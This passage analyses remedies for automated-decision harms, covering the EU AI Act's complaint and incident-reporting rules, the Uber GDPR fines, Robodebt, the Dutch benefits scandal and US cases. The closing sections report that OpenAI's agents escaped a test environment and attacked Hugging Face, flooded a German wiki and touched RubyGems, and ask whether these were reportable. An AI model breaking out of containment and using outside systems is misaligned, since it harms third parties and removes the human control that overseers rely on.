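Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the affected person, so a union, a competitor or a worried employee could complain.

A complaint under Article 85 gives the complainant few rights. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. The Act does not require the authority to decide the individual case or report back within three months, and gives the complainant no specific right to sue if the authority does nothing.

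It could still achieve something that a data protection complaint might not, because the authority receiving it can demand the provider's technical documentation and order changes to the scoring model. Those changes would help every applicant the model treats badly. The loan applicant could reasonably complain to both authorities, asking the data protection authority to correct her record and telling the other about the matching problem.

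She would have little to cite under the AI Act yet, though. The complaint procedure has applied since August 2026, but most of the duties she would accuse the lender or provider of breaking don't start until December 2027. Until then, the procedure is more useful against practices the Act already bans.

### The Uber case

The largest GDPR fine so far for automated decisions began with a driver's request for his data. Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week and for less than €6 an hour. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* reports that he asked Uber for all the data it held on him, and that the company refused or sent only part of it. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him without explanation. He suspected that an algorithm had made the decision.

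The French human rights league, LDH, which represented the drivers, also complained that Uber had made their records hard to obtain and interpret (*Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024)). PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people recover their data from platforms, worked with Ben Ali to reconstruct how the system operated.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | Period of the deactivations that the Dutch authority later examined |
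| 2020 | LDH files a collective complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority, for more than 170 drivers |
| 2021 | LDH adds to the complaint; by April the Dutch authority is investigating |
| 11 December 2023 | First fine: €10 million, over information for drivers |
| 22 July 2024 | Second fine: €290 million, for sending drivers' data outside the EU |
| 17 August 2026 | Third fine: €824,990,000, over automated deactivations |
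| 21 August 2026 | The Dutch authority makes the third fine public; Uber says it will appeal |
| 8 October 2026 | European summary of the case: Uber has appealed, with no final court decision |

The dates of the complaint and the first two fines come from CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and the date of the third from a Reuters report, Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. PersonalData.IO's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the authority began investigating data transfers in April 2021, after CNIL had forwarded the complaint.

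The Dutch authority found that Uber's software deactivated accounts with no human involvement. The software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. It also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. This breached Article 22, and Uber had also failed to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

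Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports that Uber says its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never relied on software alone to deactivate a driver permanently. It also says that few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

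The courts will have to settle whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations. Even if Uber is right that someone did, it could still lose on the temporary ones. Its point that these were brief has some legal force, because Article 22 covers only decisions with a serious effect. An hour offline probably doesn't qualify, but a week without income very likely does. The figure of 126 drivers is less persuasive, because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud.

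Even so, it helps explain why Uber calls the fine disproportionate. Privacy regulators base fines partly on a company's size, up to 4% of worldwide turnover for a breach like this. The fine is roughly 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, less than half the maximum. PPC Land adds that Uber is still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024, and that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is under challenge.

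### What the drivers received

None of the €824,990,000 goes to the drivers, and a data protection authority has no power to award them lost earnings. The drivers who complained got a finding that Uber had broken the law and, according to CNIL, were "informed". The European Data Protection Board says that Uber has stopped the violations, which should help people who drive for it now.

To get compensation, people have to go to court under Article 82 of the GDPR and show that the breach harmed them, because the Court of Justice has held that a breach alone is not enough. If a driver who cleared €500 a week lost three weeks of work to a mistaken fraud flag, a claim for €1,500 would hardly pay for a lawyer, and some of the evidence might be eight years old by now. A group claim makes more sense, and Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who founded PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the association was preparing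 one.

The finding would help such a claim, but it wouldn't settle every driver's case. It concerns suspected fraud and low ratings, while Ben Ali lost his account after organising protests, so it doesn't establish why Uber disconnected him.

Other drivers have gone straight to court. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to give several drivers information about automated decisions, and it regarded human involvement in some deactivations as little more than symbolic. In summarising its earlier work on its page *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Worker Info Exchange International, a drivers' organisation, says robo-firing was "Successfully overturned in 2023". This description is generous, because the ruling mainly gave drivers information.

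The same organisation has filed a collective action in Amsterdam over pay and the allocation of work, on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It argues that Uber's variable pay system also makes automated decisions that breach Article 22, and it wants compensation and an order for Uber to stop. An economics consultancy estimates that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). A court would want to test this estimate because the organisation paid for it.

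Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in San Francisco in April 2026. It alleges that Uber ignores Proposition 22, a California law that requires an appeals process for deactivated drivers (Wallace (2026), in *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*).

### The new Product Liability Directive

Anyone who sues over an AI system has to prove what went wrong inside it, usually with records that the other side holds. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for some claimants. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

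Suppose an insulin pump's software gives a patient too large a dose, and she ends up in hospital. She has to show that the pump was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. She first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her hospital records and the pump's dose history. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

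If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes this if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

She may receive thousands of pages and still be unable to prove how the software chose the dose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes the part she can't prove, and the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. This helps people harmed by systems that even experts struggle to explain, but she will probably still need an expert to show that the defect or link is likely.

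The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the loan applicant and the Uber drivers can't use it. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to give similar help to people suing over someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

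### The Idaho Medicaid case

American claimants can challenge a government decision under the Constitution's Due Process Clause. The clause generally requires agencies to give people understandable notice and a chance to object before taking away something they are entitled to, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains.

Around 2011, Idaho began using a new formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Many of the budgets, which pay for help with daily life, fell sharply. When people asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on their behalf in 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong.

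The court first ordered the state to restore earlier budgets until it sent proper notices, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. The lawsuit also forced the state to reveal the formula, so experts could examine it. According to the ACLU, officials had discarded about two-thirds of their historical records as incomplete or unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the budget system violated due process, partly because the formula was too unreliable.

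A settlement followed in 2017 and covered about 4,000 people. The state agreed to develop a new method and to improve its notices and appeals. The court was still dealing with disputes over the settlement years later.

The early order probably mattered most to the people who depended on the budgets, because they could keep their carers while the case went on. The Uber drivers had nothing comparable. One person would also have found it very hard to discover the discarded records through an individual appeal, since a hearing officer would have looked at her needs and not at how the state built its formula.

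Lawfare describes a workshop where a woman from Idaho with severe physical disabilities spoke about how hard it was to challenge the automated assessment. The organisers recommend that agencies never let a system's factors replace the legal test. If the test is whether care is medically necessary, a claimant should be able to prove that it is with facts outside those factors. The organisers also want government contracts to stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block challenges, because trade secrecy was the first obstacle in Idaho.

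### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case tests whether a rejected applicant can sue the software company instead of the employer. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that Workday supplies to employers, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California for race, age and disability discrimination.

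Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software recommends some candidates and rejects others. The ruling matters because Mobley could not have seen the pattern in any single employer's decisions. Each employer could say that it had rejected one candidate among many, but Workday's software had handled all his applications.

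In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its system had denied them a recommendation. Workday objected that the group could be too large to manage, since employers had used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in that period. The judge answered that widespread discrimination would not justify keeping the victims from learning about the case.

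That order settled who could be invited to join but did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and the court can still break up the group if the members' situations turn out to be too different. To win on age, the claimants can show that a specific practice put older people at a significant disadvantage, without proving that Workday meant to exclude them. Workday can defend the practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age. Both sides need statistics on how the software treated applicants of different ages, and only Workday and its customers have the data.

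## When complaints should trigger an audit

If Samira Haddad reverses the refusal, the applicant gets her loan, but the matching rule that put a stranger's debt on her file stays in use. The next person it affects will have to find the error too. An audit trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which individual complaints like this one lead to an examination of the whole system. Moreira and colleagues use a broad definition of contestability that includes such triggers, so a challenge can succeed by correcting one decision or by setting off an audit.

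Many complaint systems aim only to resolve individual complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's database is designed mainly for that purpose. The other collects reports of possible vaccine side effects, which officials monitor for patterns that no single report could reveal.

### Setting a threshold

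Suppose a larger lender refuses 10,000 applications a month. Of these applicants, 200 challenge the decision, and reviewers normally reverse 10% of the challenged refusals. The rate will vary from month to month even if nothing is wrong, and the standard deviation measures by how much:

> √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The lender sets its limit three standard deviations above the normal reversal rate, at about 16.4%, so 33 or more reversals trigger an audit. Chance alone would cause a needless audit about once in 28 years. A limit of two standard deviations would cause one about every three years, but that may be acceptable because it would catch faults sooner.

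One month, reviewers reverse 36 refusals, or 18%. Because the lender records the ground for each challenge, the auditor knows where to start:

| Ground for reversal | Normal month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Debt belongs to someone else | 4 | 21 |
| Other wrong fact | 7 | 6 |
| Overlooked evidence | 6 | 6 |
| Lender misapplied its own rule | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 36 |

Most of the 21 cases involve the same data supplier. The auditors find that the supplier changed its software six weeks earlier and has been mixing up the records of people who share a name and birth date.

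A monthly limit can miss smaller problems. If the reversal rate rose to 13%, the lender would exceed the limit in only about one month in eleven. Over six months, with 1,200 challenges, the same calculation gives a limit of 12.6%, which the lender would probably exceed. A small lender with 20 challenges a month would have a monthly limit of 30%, so it should also combine several months of challenges.

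The method also detects only changes from the normal rate, which already includes any unfairness present since the system's launch. The lender employs the reviewers, so it could keep the rate down by discouraging reversals. Reversals by courts and ombudsmen should therefore be counted separately, and a ruling that the lender's method is unlawful should trigger an audit even if the case concerns only one person.

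### Comparing groups

A normal overall rate can hide a problem that affects one group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing a group's share of complaints with its share of everyone who used the system. The test raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that

> share of complaints > β × share of applicants

where β is a multiple chosen in advance. If women over 55 make up 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, the alarm sounds once the lender can be confident that they account for more than 15% of complaints. The lender can check after every new complaint. Normally, repeated checking produces more false alarms, so the test demands stronger evidence to allow for this and for the number of groups compared.

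Some groups may complain more readily than others. To account for this, Dai and colleagues assume that a group makes at most b times as many complaints per actual harm as the average. The group's true risk is then at least β/b times the average. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But the lender has to estimate b, because it can't be calculated from complaints alone.

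Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. One version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021. However, this would have required someone to suspect myocarditis already.

They also used data on about 183,000 people whom three large American mortgage lenders refused in 2019, and simulated which of them would complain. In one simulation, people with healthier finances were more likely to complain. With β at 1.2, the same version of the test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group. The groups it flagged first were, on average, 1.7 times as likely as applicants overall to be refused despite having low debts relative to income. With β at 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 complaints. At 200 complaints a month, the invented lender would wait about three months for an alarm with β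 at 1.2 and nearly seven years with β at 1.8, so it makes sense to start with a low β.

### Refusals nobody challenges

The lender's other 9,800 refusals that month went unchallenged. If 3% of those were wrong, 294 errors remain undetected, and the 36 reversals account for only about 11% of all wrong refusals. As with the Medicare denials, people with a good case are more likely to complain, so applying the 18% reversal rate to the unchallenged refusals would overstate the errors. It would give 1,764, six times the actual number in this example.

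The lender can estimate the number of hidden errors only by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If it checks 400 and finds 12 wrong, the true number among the 9,800 is probably between about 170 and 510. At half an hour each, this would take 200 hours, a little more than one full-time job. A sample of 50 would take less time, but if 3% of refusals were wrong, it would have a 22% chance of containing no errors.

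Reviewers need to look beyond the files in the sample, as Haddad does in a contested case. Asking the applicant to confirm the main entries, or asking the supplier how it matched them, is slower but much more likely to expose the mistake.

### Who acts, and when to suspend the system

A threshold achieves little if everyone who sees the figures assumes that someone else will respond. The lender could adopt a written rule:

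If reviewers reverse 33 or more of 200 challenges in a month, the head of credit risk must open an audit within two working days. She can decline only by giving written reasons to the board's audit committee. The same applies if a random sample suggests that more than 2% of unchallenged refusals are wrong, or if a court, regulator or ombudsman finds our method unlawful in even one case. Until the audit ends, a person must check every refusal that relies on the suspected data.

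The suspension in the last sentence covers only part of the system. At about 330 wrong refusals a month, the lender would wrongly refuse roughly 300 more people during a four-week audit with no suspension. If 800 refusals a month rely on the supplier's records, checking them would take about 400 hours, which a lender of this size could probably manage.

Partial suspension works only if the lender knows roughly where the fault is. If the fault could be anywhere in the model, the lender should stop all automated refusals. The case for stopping is even stronger when a system cuts off benefits that people need for rent or food.

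### What the auditor does

The auditor should be independent of both the team that runs the model and the data supplier. The lender's contracts need to guarantee access in advance, because a supplier under suspicion has little reason to volunteer it. The work has five main steps:

1. Secure the decision logs, including those of people who never complained.
2. Get test access to the system and submit invented applications. Pairs that differ only in whether the supplier has mixed up a record would show how much the fault matters.
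3. Re-run past cases with the model version used at the time. The auditor first checks that the original data reproduce the original scores, then corrects the data and runs the cases again.
4. Search for everyone affected, using the cause of the error rather than the list of complainants.
5. Have the lender reopen those people's decisions without waiting for them to complain.

In the example, the lender refused 15,000 people in the six weeks after the supplier changed its software. The auditor finds that 1,200 of the refusals relied on the supplier's records and that 520 of those records included another person's debt. Removing the false debts raises 310 applicants above the approval threshold. The lender would still have refused the other 210, but they need corrected records too.

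The lender should write to all 520 people and offer the 310 their loans without a new application. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so a late approval may not fully make up for the refusal. The auditor may also find people who got loans because the supplier gave them someone else's clean record. The lender should correct those records, but cancelling loans over a mistake the borrowers didn't make would be harsh.

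### The AI Act's triggers

The AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems:

| Article | Who acts | What sets it off | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider | Nothing in particular; the duty is continuous | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers |
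| 26 | Deployer | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Tell the provider and the authority, and suspend use |
| 79 | Market surveillance authority | Sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk | Evaluate it and, if it breaks the Act, order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it |
| 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | A need for information to do their job | Obtain documents and, if these are not enough, request technical testing |

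None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for acting. "Risk" here includes harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only when it exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. A company that has not set its own threshold could therefore see reversals rise for months and still claim it had no reason to act. Banks have somewhat more latitude because they can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

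The invented case also exposes a gap in the duty to suspend a model, because the scoring model works as its provider intended and the fault lies in the data that the lender buys. The lender could argue that the model itself presents no risk, so there is no duty to suspend it. The applicants might do better to rely on the GDPR, which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay.

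Providers must describe their monitoring in a written plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties in Articles 20 and 26 start for uses such as credit scoring. Articles 72, 77 and 79 are outside the postponed sections, so their starting date is uncertain for the same reason as Article 86's.

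The 2026 changes also require rights bodies to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. EDRi says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weaken or complicate this oversight. The regulation preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to ask companies directly. But a body without such a power now depends on the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Rights bodies can still ask the authority to organise testing if the documents don't show whether a system has violated someone's rights.

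### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. A program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The program would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the fortnights when she was on benefits. Unless she proved that she had earned nothing in those fortnights, the government would demand money back.

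The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the Royal Commission's finding that, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services had advised officials that averaging income in this way was unlawful. The proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, neither appealed nor changed its method. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal would have made the cases public. The newspaper quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". A minister in a later government says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*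 that the tribunal faulted the use of averaging in at least 424 cases.

A trigger based on the number of appeals might have failed. Carney says in a University of Sydney interview (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. But his reasoning applied to every debt calculated by averaging income, so a single ruling should have been enough to trigger an audit of the scheme.

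The department had no reliable way to make that happen. The official in charge of its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended systems for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended publishing such decisions and empowering a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

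Outside scrutiny failed too. After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, an official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until late 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. It later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

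An auditor who has to rely on the documents that an organisation chooses to hand over can end up protecting the system under examination.

Robodebt involved little that most people would call AI. The program did simple arithmetic and didn't learn from data or predict anything. The government treated the results as evidence, and automation allowed it to repeat that mistake on a huge scale.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

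The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. For years, it demanded the full amount back from parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to prove they had paid their own share of the costs. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

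In this case, a trigger based on successful appeals would rarely have prompted an audit. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that the law required parents to repay everything. Parents therefore lost cases they should have won, and officials could treat the low reversal rate as proof that the system worked. A better trigger would have been a direct measure of harm, such as the number of families who had to repay a full year's benefit over a minor error.

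The tax authority also ignored other warnings for too long. In 2014 it stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used one childminding agency that it suspected of fraud. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser recommended that it compensate them. That August, the National Ombudsman's report on 232 of the families, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), found their treatment disproportionately harsh and also recommended compensation. The first payments came more than two years later. Nobody had required the tax authority to respond to such findings by looking for other parents in the same position, and tens of thousands eventually turned out to be affected.

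AI played a larger part in the Dutch case than in Robodebt, though it was not the main cause. The tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as a risk factor. Comparing how often the model selected citizens and non-citizens could have revealed a disparity years earlier. But officials first acted against the childminding agency's customers because they suspected the agency, and they demanded full repayment because of how they and judges read the law. Removing the model would have changed which families the authority examined, but a parent who made a small mistake on her form could still have had to repay everything.

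## Reporting serious incidents to the authorities

In both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, officials knew of serious problems years before anyone outside could make them act. Incident reporting rules are meant to shorten that delay for the worst harms. A company has to report such a harm to a public authority within days, even if the affected person never complains. The authority can then make the company fix or withdraw the system, but it doesn't decide that person's case.

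### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

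The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which businesses have criticised because they can't tell what to report.

A refused borrower or a suspended driver would usually have to rely on the part of the definition about fundamental rights, which sets no minimum degree of harm. Read literally, it might cover even a single debt listed on the wrong person's credit file, because EU law protects people's right to accurate personal data. In practice, providers seem more likely to report too few incidents than too many, because it is easier to dispute that anyone broke the law than to dispute that someone has died. Uber still denies breaching Article 22 despite its fine, and a company that thinks it broke no law would see nothing to report.

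### From the first suspicion to the full report

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed to the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

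Suppose an ambulance control room uses software to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use under the Act. On 1 March the software ranks a man's chest pain as non-urgent, and he dies before the ambulance arrives. On 4 March a supervisor listens to the recording and suspects the software. The control room must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If it waits until 11 March, the provider may have only three days left to report, because the ten days probably started when the supervisor became suspicious.

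The provider won't know much by then, so the Act lets it send an incomplete report first. It might write:

> On 1 March at 06:12, version 3.1 of our call-ranking software classed a call about chest pain as non-urgent. The caller died before an ambulance arrived at 07:05. The control room told us on 11 March. We suspect that the software misinterpreted his dialect, but we have not confirmed this. We have saved the recording, the log and a copy of this version. A dispatcher now checks every call that the software classes as non-urgent. We will send our full findings by 11 April.

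The Act sets no deadline for the complete report, so the provider chose the last date itself. In that report, the provider should explain the cause, state whether the software misjudged other calls, and describe the changes it has made.

The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. If it retrained the software on more dialects without keeping a copy of version 3.1, nobody could replay the call to see what went wrong.

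The authority has seven days from the first report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must also notify the European Commission immediately. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. This could help in a discrimination case, because an equality body may recognise a pattern from complaints it has already received.

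Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices and providers that already report under equivalent EU rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### The draft guidance and the delay

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a draft reporting form, on 26 September. According to the law firm Hunton (2025), the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. It also explains how the reporting duty fits with other reporting laws, including those on cybersecurity and on banks' computer systems. Taylor Wessing adds that the seriousness of property damage depends partly on how important the property is and whether the damage is permanent.

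The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025. Its consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), offers only the drafts, so the details may still change. The page gives August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty, but the 2026 delay has put that date in doubt.

It is unclear whether Article 73 applies yet, for the same reason as with the right to an explanation in Article 86. Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are postponed. The control room's duty to pass on what it knows is in Article 26, which the EU clearly did postpone. So even if the provider already has to report, its customers may not yet have to tell it about the death.

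### The most capable general-purpose models

The Act has a separate rule for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

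The Act doesn't say how many days that is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives the deadlines for the first report:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
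| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

In the first report, the company must state when the incident happened, what harm it caused and to whom, which model was involved, what chain of events led to it, and what evidence exists. The company must also describe its own response and recommend what the authorities should do. It can leave gaps if it states what it doesn't yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

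By the end, the company must also have analysed the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must include patterns from its monitoring that may be connected, such as near misses, and keep the documents for at least five years. This is much closer to a complete procedure than Article 73, which requires no updates and sets no final deadline.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template that follows the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Oddly, the template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, as act legal points out.

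The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A unit that small could probably examine a few incidents closely, but it would have to rely on companies' own accounts of many others.

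### California and New York

As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed SB 53, which requires reporting by developers of frontier models, defined as models trained using more than 10^26 operations.

These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

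The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It doesn't cover discrimination or false statements about someone.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition, and the paper concludes that none of the incidents so far in which AI agents broke out of test environments has clearly done so.

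| Regime | Who reports | Who receives the report | First report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Start date disputed |
| AI Act Article 55 with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In force; deadlines bind only through the Code |
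| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York and Illinois | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |

### The report OpenAI filed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office.

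Outsiders could not tell at first which incidents OpenAI had reported. In early September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also left about 18,000 messages on a German wiki. When journalists asked about the wiki, a Commission spokesperson said, "We have indeed received an incident report" (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026)), suggesting that OpenAI had reported it. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the wiki or about a third incident, which involved a software registry called RubyGems.

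Euractiv's account is later and more specific, so it is probably right, but outsiders cannot check it because the Commission has not published the report.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents.

The main difficulty is the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta explain that the attack arguably falls outside it, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but guidelines don't bind a court, so a company could accept the Commission's reading after one incident and reject it after the next.

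Lawyers have also argued that the Act does not cover testing, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, a company might not have to report an unreleased model that escapes during a test, even if it damages an outsider's systems. That would be strange, since the outsider suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale.

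Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may have had no duty to report. Hennis wrote this when the report still seemed to concern the wiki, and the argument is persuasive for that incident. Agents filled a dormant website with messages, which is much less severe than a death or serious property damage. The Code also gives little support for a duty to report, because the wiki incident does not fit neatly into its categories of security breaches and serious harm (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

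Hennis's argument is weaker for the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI signed the Code, which expressly lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days. OpenAI had therefore agreed to report an incident of this kind, whatever the Act requires. The gap in the Act matters more for companies that haven't signed the Code.

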